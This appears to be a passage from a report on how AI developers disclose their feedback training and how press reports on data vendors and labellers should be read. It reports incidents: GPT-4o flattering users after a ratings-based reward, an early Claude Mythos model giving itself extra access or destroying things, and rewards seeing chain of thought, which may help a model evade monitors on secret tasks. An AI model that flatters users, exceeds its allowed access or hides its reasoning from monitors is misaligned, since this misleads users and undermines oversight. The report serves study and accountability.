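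The lab's graders also have to accept the answers on the form as given, including OpenAI's "No" to the question about users' interactions with GPT-6 Astra. The index has the same weakness, because a confident false statement could receive a point when a truthful but incomplete one would not.

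## What corrections and incident reports reveal about routine documents

Scorers can't check most of what developers state, but occasionally a developer reviews its own training, usually after a model has misbehaved, and publishes what it found. Readers can then compare the new account with what the company had said before. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several such accounts since 2025, and readers couldn't have guessed most of them from the companies' earlier statements.

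### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days after the rollout, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, and it then restored the previous version. It had thought the update too subtle to announce, and later admitted that its release notes had contained too little about the changes.

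OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was also short. The company mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach models to apply the Model Spec, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A reader would have assumed the ratings had long been part of training. Only the fuller account, published later that week, explained that the update had added a reward based on them. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

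The second post covers more of the feedback than the training sections of OpenAI's recent system cards do. People or existing models write the replies used for fine-tuning. The rewards come from several sources and take into account whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. OpenAI writes that the set of rewards and "their relative weighting" shape the model's behaviour, but it doesn't give the weights.

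OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how this can happen even if the primary reward scores every answer exactly as before. Suppose that

total reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × thumbs reward

where w is the weight on users' ratings. The primary reward gives a frank answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward gives it 2 points less. With w at 0.2, the frank answer still wins by 0.4 points. With w at 0.4, it loses by 0.2, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

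OpenAI's checks before release were poorly suited to catching this. None measured sycophancy specifically. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, but one of its measures in such trials is the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down rating, and a model trained to earn good ratings should do well on it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial seemed to like it.

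The evidence does not establish that thumbs-ups alone made ChatGPT's responses more flattering. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

### A reward for one personality

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a stranger habit to a particular reward. The company's models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and staff checked it for verbal tics. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the cause only after the habit had worsened with GPT-5.4.

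The creatures turned up mostly in conversations with people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response without it:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Staff then used Codex to compare outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs from the same training task that didn't. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

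OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins also increased without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, some playful answers mention goblins, and the model learns to produce more such answers. Some of these then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforces the pattern. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but its training started before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

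The link between the habit and the reward is well supported, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. How the habit spread is less certain, because OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward or without the reused answers. Outside researchers used this kind of retraining to test the sources of sycophancy in Olmo 3.

OpenAI's standard description of its training data gives no indication of any of this. Even the EU summary for GPT-5.5, published three months after the goblin account, does not indicate that OpenAI had a separate reward for one of ChatGPT's personalities. The goblin account does not specify who or what produced the Nerdy scores, which could have come from an AI judge with written instructions or from a reward model trained on people's choices.

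### Graders that could see the model's reasoning

Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), for signs that the model intends to cheat or deceive. They can rely on it much less if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks good, so developers try to hide the reasoning from whatever scores the answers.

On 5 December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and wrote in it that its reinforcement learning included no rewards or penalties based on the content of the model's reasoning.

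Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported an exception. Because of a technical error, the reward had been based partly on the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (attempts at a task). All of these episodes involved a simulated user asking for long reports on subjects related to misuse, and a disproportionate number came late in training. A reader in February 2026 would have concluded that the problem was very small.

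Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a much larger error. Code that calculated rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which score answers as a reward model does. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't say what share of their episodes it affected, but the share for Mythos Preview was at least 800 times the one the company had earlier reported for Opus 4.6.

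Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason without leaving a trace or to keep secrets. In one test, the model has to finish a secret task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error could have contributed to the higher rate, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors.

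Anthropic's explanation of the error does not include how staff found it. An outside estimate suggests that finding it sooner would have been fairly easy. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety group argues that a few hours' work should have exposed the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It suggests looking at 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance of drawing none of them would be

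0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,000. For an error in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, the same check would have less than a 1% chance of finding even one. The check also works only if the person doing it knows that the reasoning should not be there, and Redwood describes its ideas about what happened inside Anthropic as speculation.

Redwood also counts an earlier case, Claude Opus 4, which it attributes to Anthropic's unclear priorities about whether to keep reasoning away from graders. It credits Anthropic and METR, an independent evaluator, with clearing the matter up. Anthropic had shared unredacted drafts of its report on Opus 4 and 4.1 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's follow-up questions, which a reader of the published card could not have asked, helped the company notice that its staff had misunderstood one another.

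In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding this mistake. It had noticed that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their bad intentions in their reasoning, and had heard that staff worked hard to protect this. But OpenAI turned out to have accidentally graded reasoning too. After investigating, OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have made the affected models' reasoning substantially harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* supports that conclusion. In the reviewer's judgement, the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have raised about deploying those models. The episode shows that even well-informed outsiders can guess wrong about a company's training.

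The standard training section of the Opus 4.6 card mentions both RLHF and RLAIF, and the error does not make that false. But the section does not describe what the judges could see. The six questions for a full account of feedback do not cover this either, although a model can learn very different things depending on whether a judge reads only its answer or also its reasoning.

### The puzzles Claude Opus 4.5 had trained on

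In the ARC-AGI-1 test, a model sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. Anthropic originally reported that it trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training puzzles. In a short changelog entry dated 24 November 2025, it corrected this, saying it had used a reshuffled split made from both the public training and test puzzles.

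In the same entry, Anthropic corrected a chart by replacing scores on the public test puzzles with scores on a semi-private set that it had kept out of training. The card's first readers therefore saw results on puzzles that the model might have been trained on, alongside a statement that it had not been. They could not have detected this from the card. The correction doesn't undermine the ARC Prize Foundation's score of 80.0% for Opus 4.5, which came from puzzles that Anthropic had not trained on.

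The corrected page states that Opus 4.5 trained on "the public dataset for ARC-AGI-1", but doesn't explain that the dataset includes the public test puzzles. That detail is in the changelog, 26 pages earlier, so someone who reads only the corrected page could still think the training data excluded those puzzles.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says its filters removed documents from the training data that closely resembled the tests, but missed rephrased questions and answers from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. In one example, the model wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237. The sum is 60,671, but 237 is the right answer to the competition question, so the model had probably memorised it.

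### Honest disclosures and accurate ones

A company can honestly report what it believes about its training and still be wrong about what it did. Nothing in the ARC-AGI-1 correction suggests that Anthropic knew its first statement was wrong, and a company that wanted to deceive readers would have had little reason to correct it. Most likely, the people who wrote the card misunderstood what the people who trained the model had done.

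The February figure for Opus 4.6 may well have been correct for the error that Anthropic knew about. It still misled readers about the model as a whole, because Anthropic had not yet found a second, apparently larger error, or the people writing the card did not know about it.

A company can more easily be wrong when it denies using a kind of feedback than when it says it used one. "We used RLHF" is true if the company used it at least once, but "No reward depended on the model's reasoning" is false if a single badly built task let the reward depend on it. Readers have reason to ask how a company checked a sweeping denial, even if the company has a good record of honesty. The same applies to a "No" in an EU summary, which a company can give in good faith without having searched all of its data.

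A statement can also be accurate but nearly useless. For example, OpenAI's usual sentence about users and trainers would have been true of GPT-4o both before and after the sycophantic update.

### How much the companies know

The investigations also show that companies already have much of the detail that their routine documents leave out. OpenAI had to compare the scores that a single reward gave to different outputs, dataset by dataset, to trace the goblins. Anthropic had to count its episodes and sort them by type of task before it could report that 8% were affected. Either company could presumably publish a rough breakdown of its rewards or tasks without collecting much new information.

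Anthropic redacted several passages on training in the Mythos Preview update to protect intellectual property, but made the full text available to its technical staff and some outside reviewers. The update does describe one set of rewards quite precisely. When staff tried an early version of the model, it sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or destroyed things while working around an obstacle. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour but gave no reward for finishing the job, because such a reward might have taught the model to misbehave less visibly.

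A company cannot predict what rewards will do just from its records of them. OpenAI knew it had added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training and still did not predict the result. Staff had also noticed the goblins months before they could explain them. If a developer published all its reward weights, readers would know its feedback mix but would still have to test the model to learn how it behaves.

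### Whether corrections are a reason for trust

When a company publishes its mistakes, that is a good reason to trust it more. Corrections are somewhat embarrassing and give critics material, so a company that cared only about appearances would stay silent. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's processes were inadequate, but it also writes that the company's openness about these errors helps with trust.

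A correction is better evidence of a company's candour if outsiders couldn't have seen the problem anyway. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had started flattering users. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that, before OpenAI published its explanation, people had found an instruction in Codex telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins. OpenAI could have said much less in both cases, but it could hardly have said nothing. Accidental grading of reasoning is different because outsiders can't see what a reward model is given. Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures on that subject are therefore better evidence of candour, and so is the ARC-AGI-1 correction.

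It would be a mistake to rank companies by how many errors they have published. The public sees only the errors that a company both finds and reports:

published errors = errors made × share found × share published

The absence of similar reports from another developer is weak evidence that its training went to plan, because a company that never looked for errors would have none to publish. A company that made five errors, found them all and published them all would have the same number on record as one that made 50, found ten and published five. Anthropic has published more errors since April. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* has headings on exposing reasoning to graders "quite a lot" and on training directly on misaligned behaviour, both from the company's August 2026 report. This could mean that Anthropic makes more mistakes than its competitors or that it looks harder for mistakes.

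The errors that become known are also unlikely to be typical. Staff can search millions of conversations for the word "goblin", and a safety researcher had noticed the habit before anyone started counting. If a badly weighted reward made a model slightly too confident about medical questions, staff couldn't find the problem by searching for a single word, and users might rate the answers highly.

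## Press reports, contractors' accounts and leaks: where "reportedly" comes from

Developers rarely name their data vendors, and they publish almost nothing about what raters earn or what human feedback costs. Most of what the public knows about this comes from journalists, workers, vendors and documents left publicly accessible online. People who repeat it often add "reportedly".

### What the word does

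A writer who uses "reportedly" has no first-hand source for a claim and is leaving someone else responsible for it. That is honest and often unavoidable, but readers can't tell from the word who that person is. It could be a journalist who has seen payslips, an unnamed employee, the head of a rival company, or another writer who also had no first-hand source.

In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME magazine, Perrigo (2023) used "reportedly" in a way that lets readers tell which claims the magazine had checked. Perrigo wrote that OpenAI was "reportedly" in talks with investors and linked to the newspaper article where the claim appeared. For the investigation's own findings, Perrigo described the documents and interviews behind them.

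The word "reportedly" shows that a claim is second-hand, but not whether it has changed in the retelling. People of Color in Tech's *OpenAI Paid Kenyan Workers Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), published six days later, states that ChatGPT had "reportedly" been prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Perrigo had written this about GPT-3, an earlier model, to explain why OpenAI wanted a safety system. The article also describes the workers as moderating the platform's content, but they had labelled text to train a detector.

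### The Kenyan labellers

Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, from OpenAI and its contractor Sama, and interviewed four Sama employees, who all asked to remain anonymous. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child abuse, murder and torture in detail. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled them. Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned.

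OpenAI confirmed the central point. It told Perrigo that Sama's workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it eventually built into ChatGPT, and to removing such content from training data. Nobody needs to write "reportedly" about that any more. The details of the work are still in dispute:

| | Workers and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
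| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; some workers could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

The contract figures can be used to roughly check the workload. OpenAI put the value of the contracts at about $150,000 and paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which comes to 12,000 hours, or about 1,300 shifts. At Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, the workers would have labelled about 93,000 passages. At the workers' figure of 150 to 250, they would have labelled 200,000 to 333,000. "Tens of thousands" fits Sama's figure better, but the workers could also be right if several of them labelled the same passage.

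The workers' labels trained a detector, although people often cite this case as evidence about RLHF. Perrigo does not report that the workers compared ChatGPT's answers or that OpenAI used their labels in a reward. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and Sama paid the Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour. The usual summary merges these payments by saying that OpenAI paid the workers less than $2.

A later account in Business Today Kenya appears to be only partly independent of Perrigo's reporting. It describes a CBS television interview with Naftali Wambalo, a former labeller who gave his name and said the pay was less than $2 an hour before tax. His testimony is separate evidence, and it is stronger because he is named. But the article also gives a range of $1.32 to $2 "depending on seniority and performance", which matches Perrigo's figures and wording, so citing both articles for the range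 would probably mean citing one investigation twice.

Sama announced in November 2026 that it was closing, because of financial difficulties caused by lawsuits.

### Leaked instructions

Two leaks in 2025 involved Surge AI, one of the largest data vendors, whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* (2025) describes a Surge spreadsheet of more than 120 websites that workers could use when helping fine-tune Anthropic's models. The permitted sites included Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, and a list of sites to avoid included The New York Times and Reddit.

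Anthropic told Business Insider that it had not known about the spreadsheet and that a vendor had created it "without our involvement". Surge declined to comment on that point. Anthropic's reply leaves open whether it trained on work that Surge's contractors did using the spreadsheet. The reply also suggests that a developer may not know all the instructions its raters follow, in which case publishing every guideline in its own files would not disclose them all.

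The list doesn't show that Claude learned from those websites. A contractor might have used the Mayo Clinic's site to check a drug dose, copied a passage from it into a prompt, or never opened it. The Mayo Clinic told Business Insider that it had no agreement letting Anthropic train on its data. The lack of an agreement would matter far more if contractors had copied the site's text than if they had only checked facts there.

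Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* hedges the wrong claim. It says that Surge "reportedly" created the document, though Anthropic had already confirmed that a vendor made the list. It also states as fact that the document exposed "the data sources used to fine-tune Claude", though nobody had established whether text from any of the sites reached Claude.

The other leak was a set of safety guidelines that Surge had left open to the public. According to Futurism, Surge last updated them in July 2024, and they covered topics including medical advice, hate speech and violence. Blum (2025), who reported the leak for Inc. magazine, quotes an instruction to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Le Bonniec, a critic quoted in the same article, argued that a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking "is baked into this model".

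That goes further than the evidence, since the document shows only that Surge gave the instruction. It would have shaped a released model only if workers followed it, a client accepted their labels and trained on them, and later training left the effect in place. Developers discard much of the data they buy, so it is far from certain that a client trained on these labels. Surge also works for several developers, and a guideline written for one may not apply to another.

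Leaks of this kind tend to happen once. Blum notes that Scale AI, a competitor, had made a similar mistake earlier in 2025 and began restricting its documents after Business Insider reported it. Outsiders therefore see one project on one date, and usually can't see how the instructions changed afterwards.

### What vendors' figures can show

Journalists learn more about vendors than about developers' purchases, partly because vendors want investors and publicity. *Feeding the machine*, a late 2025 feature in The Verge, describes how the business moved from simple ratings towards work by lawyers, consultants and other professionals. People in the industry said a rubric can take ten hours or more, and that developers order tens or hundreds of thousands of them for one training run.

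Those numbers are at least plausible. If contractors earn $45 an hour, a starting rate in one 2026 advertisement for copywriting work, 100,000 rubrics would cost

100,000 × 10 × $45 = $45 million

in pay alone. A large developer could afford that. But a rubric is an instruction for a judge, so the estimate doesn't reveal how many judgements the developer collected with it.

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives some of the most detailed figures for a vendor. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from companies that develop foundation models, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from a financial document, so they are better evidence than an executive's promotional claims.

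The summary's growth figures still seem inconsistent. According to the summary, revenue grew 70% from a year earlier, and the half-year total exceeded revenue for all of 2025. Growth of 70% would put revenue for the first half of 2025 at about $361 million, leaving less than $253 million for the second half. Revenue would have had to fall sharply while the company's chief executive was calling it the fastest-growing in history. One of the two comparisons probably went wrong between the document and the summary.

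Even accurate revenue figures would not show how much any one developer spent or on which model. Mercor also sells evaluations, which a developer can use to test a model without training on the results.

Some of the latest vendor news rests on anonymous sources. In November 2026, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cited "two people with knowledge of the plan" for its report that Mercor planned to seek Chinese developers as customers. This attribution is more useful than "reportedly" because readers learn how many sources there were and why they might know. Readers still can't judge the sources' motives, and the plan may change.

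### Workers who don't know the client

bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people doing this work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups paying white-collar workers to teach their jobs to AI models.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a worker it calls Katya, who took a job with Mercor after AI had automated much of the content marketing she used to do. Mercor required her to install monitoring software and added her to a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and long lists of criteria for a good answer.

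Managers called the customer only "the client". Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Whether the client used any of the work is unknown.

Her testimony is good evidence about the tasks, instructions, pay and sudden cancellations, which she saw directly, but it can't establish which company's chatbot she worked on. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been Mercor customers, but so have others, and a guess based on the style of the answers could easily be wrong. Confidentiality agreements and project code names make such guesses hard to check.

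Katya's next job was to assess conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. This suggests that a contractor may read what a user types, even if the user never presses a feedback button. Her ratings could have been used in a training reward or only to test the product, and she had no way to tell which.

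Most of the workers in the feature used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. The pseudonyms make their accounts harder to verify, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. But Katya had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since she liked the work and thought the pay was good.

Lawsuits could eventually reveal more. According to *Feeding the machine*, Scale and Surge both face claims in California over pay. The case against Surge, filed in May 2025, alleges that the company wrongly classed its workers as independent contractors, and no public ruling or settlement had appeared by November 2026. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, but the court record might come to include instructions and project histories, because such cases can depend on how closely a company controlled the work. The record would probably contain less about what the clients did with the data.

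### What staff say in interviews

Interviews with developers' staff are first-hand and sometimes more informative than system cards. *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, published by The Transcript Desk, is an edited transcript of a 2026 podcast with Dubois, a co-lead of one of OpenAI's post-training teams. He said that OpenAI had "primarily optimized" models like o1-preview and o3 for verifiable rewards, on problems whose answers are easy to test. OpenAI has since applied similar methods to less clear-cut work, to make models useful to people.

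This statement about named models comes from someone who helped train them, and it ranks one kind of feedback above the others. It gives no percentage and doesn't specify who or what judges usefulness in the later models.

Dubois also explained that separate teams at OpenAI work on particular uses, and Dubois's team decides which of their improvements go into the final training run for a release. Perhaps half of the teams will have something ready for one model, and the rest may catch up in the next. A contractor's good work could therefore miss the next release and influence a later model, or none.

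Listeners could easily mistake some other passages for descriptions of OpenAI's methods. Dubois said that developers first train on example answers and then use reinforcement learning, but had already said this was standard practice outside OpenAI. When the interviewer asked which algorithms Dubois used, Dubois replied, "I can't discuss specifically what we are using at OpenAI". Dubois then praised GRPO, which samples many answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones, as a method that works well in the open-source world. Readers of an article that quoted only the praise would think OpenAI had confirmed using GRPO.

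Anthropic's staff have been more open about Claude's constitution. Introducing an interview about it, Lawfare writes that the document has "a direct role" in Claude's training and that the discussion covers its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Readers couldn't infer this from the constitution's existence alone, but it doesn't show how much AI feedback counted.

### "Claude is trained mostly on AI feedback"

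This claim has some basis in fact, because Anthropic's May 2023 post *Claude’s Constitution* links the method to the company's first product, calling Claude "our AI assistant trained with Constitutional AI". The post also says that in Anthropic's tests, a model trained this way "received no human data on harmlessness".

That sentence describes only a model in a test, and it covers only harmlessness. In the 2022 research, people still judged helpfulness.

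Edwards (2023) covered the post that week for the technology site Ars Technica in *AI gains “values” with Anthropic’s new Constitutional AI chatbot approach*. The opening paragraph says that the approach works "without relying on human feedback to rate responses" and doesn't mention harmlessness. Edwards correctly explains further down that AI feedback picks the more harmless answer, but anyone who quotes only the opening will miss this limit. Edwards also attributes to Claude a test result that Anthropic had reported for "our CAI-model".

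Later summaries often go further and say that Anthropic makes Claude both helpful and harmless without much human feedback. Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, includes part of the qualification they omit, writing that Claude uses the principles to revise its answers "rather than relying solely on human feedback". The word "solely" implies that some human feedback is still used, but Nolan's wording doesn't specify that the reduction in human feedback applies only to harmlessness.

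None of these sources supports "mostly", and Anthropic has not published a figure for Claude. An accurate version would be "Anthropic stated in May 2023 that it trained Claude with Constitutional AI, in which an AI model judges harmlessness."

### "Each leading lab spends $1 billion a year on human data"

*How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) attributes this figure to TIME's "2025 investigation" of the data industry. Foundation Capital's *A system of agents brings 'services as software' to life* gives the same figure without a source. A reader who found both might think two firms had reached the figure separately.

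Lu and Foundation Capital almost certainly took the figure from a June 2025 TIME article about Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI. TIME attributed the figure to Garrett Lord, the chief executive of Handshake, a rival vendor. Foundation Capital's article also repeats another executive's comparison of the deal to an exploding oil pipeline, which appeared in the same TIME article. The figure is therefore one person's estimate, though Lu presented it as the finding of an investigation and Foundation Capital stated it as fact.

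Lord may well be right, since a vendor hears a lot about its customers' budgets. But Lord's company benefits if investors believe demand is enormous. Foundation Capital has a similar interest, because it helped start Turing, another vendor.

The best independent comparison is also rough. *Feeding the machine* says there are "no good statistics" on this spending, and gives estimates from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. If five companies accounted for 90% of $10 billion, they would have spent an average of $1.8 billion each, nearly twice Lord's figure, so the two estimates together show little more than that the sums are large.

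### "OpenAI and Google buy their human data from Scale AI"

A claim like this can become doubtful within a month. In the same June 2025 article, TIME wrote that OpenAI and Google had "reportedly" begun winding down their work with Scale after the Meta deal. Spokespeople for both companies declined to comment but pointed the magazine to other outlets' reports that said so. The companies encouraged the story without confirming it themselves.

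One of those reports, from Reuters, relied on unnamed sources. Citing both TIME and Reuters does not provide two independent confirmations. Foundation Capital's version left out the caution and said that Google and OpenAI "have been cutting ties".

By September, Scale's interim chief executive was saying on stage that the company still worked with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The executive is a named source, but had a clear incentive to reassure customers. The statement is also compatible with the earlier reports, because a developer can reduce its orders without ending them, or leave and return. *Feeding the machine* adds that all the AI developers use several suppliers, so "OpenAI buys its human data from Scale" would probably be misleading even while Scale was working for OpenAI.

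Mercor's list of customers should also include dates, because Meta suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March 2026 and, according to 茄子, had not resumed it by late July.

### Wording that keeps the source visible

Most of these errors would be easy to spot if writers named the source, the date and the model version each time. The right verb depends on the evidence:

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
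|---|---|
| A statement by the developer | "OpenAI stated in January 2023 that Sama's workers helped build a detector later used in ChatGPT." |
| Documents a journalist has read | "Documents seen by TIME put take-home pay at about $1.32 to $2 an hour, though Sama gave a higher range." |
| A named person with an interest | "Garrett Lord, who sells training data, estimated in June 2025 that each leading company spent about $1 billion a year." |
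| Unnamed people | "Two people with knowledge of the plan told The Information in November 2026 that Mercor would open an office in Asia." |
| The writer's own reasoning | "Mercor's contractors earned about $400 million in the first half of 2026, inferred from its revenue and the share it pays out." |

When a press report cites "documents seen by" the outlet, those documents may describe a rule that people ignored. Mann, in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation*, cites "internal guidelines reviewed by The Information". The guidelines are evidence that Meta set limits on how some engineers could use rivals' coding tools, but they don't show whether the engineers complied or whether any output from those tools ended up in Meta's training data.

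Writers should also keep the small words that limit a claim. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI attributes some of the training data to users "or" human trainers and researchers. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists data from users "and" data from human trainers, so OpenAI appears to have confirmed both.

"Reportedly" is still useful when a writer can't reach the original source, as long as the sentence names who made the report. Once the developer confirms the claim, the writer should drop the word but still give the date and model. Dubois's remark about verifiable rewards, for example, is good evidence about o3 but weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

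## Why developers hold details back, and the arguments for telling more

Developers may have good reasons for not naming their data vendors or disclosing how many preference labels they use. Companies have stated some of these reasons in writing, but outsiders have to infer others from what the companies could lose by disclosing more.

### Competitors could copy what works

Developers don't use a lot of the feedback data they buy, so much of the cost of feedback comes from finding out which kinds improve a model. A competitor that learned which data had worked could avoid most of that waste, and the developer could not take the information back.

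At least one developer has clearly used a competitor's published method. Google drew loosely on Anthropic's Constitutional AI when it revised bad answers for Gemini 2.5. Anthropic may have been glad to see a safety method spread, but it would presumably be less glad to see competitors adopt a method for making Claude better at programming.

OpenAI cited competition when it withheld GPT-4's training method. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. The European Commission accepted this kind of argument when it decided not to ask for the exact mix of data sources.

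The Commission's decision is a weaker precedent than it looks. The Commission asked for specific details only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law, such as copyright, and did not discuss how feedback shapes a model's behaviour. It also lets developers disclose more than the form requires.

NVIDIA, DeepSeek and Zhipu have stayed in business while publishing far more about their feedback than OpenAI does. But NVIDIA sells chips to the companies that might copy it, so its openness doesn't show that OpenAI could publish the same details without harming its business. A developer that discloses alone also helps its competitors and gets nothing back, so it might stay silent even if it would prefer everyone to disclose. Requiring every developer to disclose would remove much of that disadvantage, though the company with the best methods would still lose the most.

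### Distillation and manipulation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, but it used some of its prompts to have Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect using Claude as a reward model for a competitor.

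Anthropic is an interested party, and it uses the accusation in the same post to argue for export controls on chips. It does say that it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, but it doesn't say which DeepSeek model the grades helped to train, so the accusation isn't evidence about V4.

Distillation is a good reason to guard a model's outputs, but a much weaker reason to withhold facts about its training. By Anthropic's account, the three companies got what they wanted by asking Claude questions. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, and knowing how many raters Anthropic uses would not have helped MiniMax do so. There is a stronger case for withholding rubrics, because a competitor that had Anthropic's could give them to Claude and get grades closer to the ones Anthropic uses.

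The Commission treats distillation as a reason for more disclosure. If developers state which public models they used in training, companies can find out how others have used their models.

Details about feedback could also help people manipulate a model. Anthropic writes that some of the information relevant to its safety work could be useful to malicious actors. User ratings are an obvious target. If someone knew that 10,000 users had rated a certain kind of answer and 6,000 of them liked it, they could work out that just over 2,000 fake thumbs-downs would turn the majority against it. Knowing that users supplied 5% of all feedback would barely help them, because that figure doesn't show how many ratings there were on any subject.

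Casper and colleagues acknowledge that publishing details critical to a model's capabilities could spread technology that people might misuse, but they argue that developers can often describe safety measures without revealing anything others could build from.

### Lawsuits and changing pipelines

Developers probably withhold some details because of legal risk, although a company has little to gain by saying so. The EU summaries are partly meant to help people enforce their rights, which the Commission thinks may include rights over personal data as well as copyright. Any specific disclosure could therefore be used as evidence against the company that made it.

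Eighty pages of published rules for raters might also help the workers' lawyers in a labour dispute like the case against Surge AI, where the company's control over its workers may matter.

Even an honest developer could face years of litigation over an accurate sentence about users' chats, even if it eventually won. That burden is real, but silence to avoid lawsuits protects the company partly at the expense of people who may have a valid claim, so it deserves less sympathy than silence to protect trade secrets or security. It also doesn't keep regulators away. Casper and colleagues note that by 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission was already asking OpenAI questions similar to theirs, after problems with ChatGPT.

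Developers also change their training so often that a precise statement may soon be out of date. NVIDIA changed how it trained on software engineering within four months of describing its method. Including a date and a model name solves most of this problem. A statement such as "AI judges supplied 60% of the preference labels for the model we released in May" remains true even if the company changes its method in June. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) recommends that developers keep earlier versions of their EU summaries, tell readers where to find them, and state when they have no information for a section so that readers don't have to interpret a blank.

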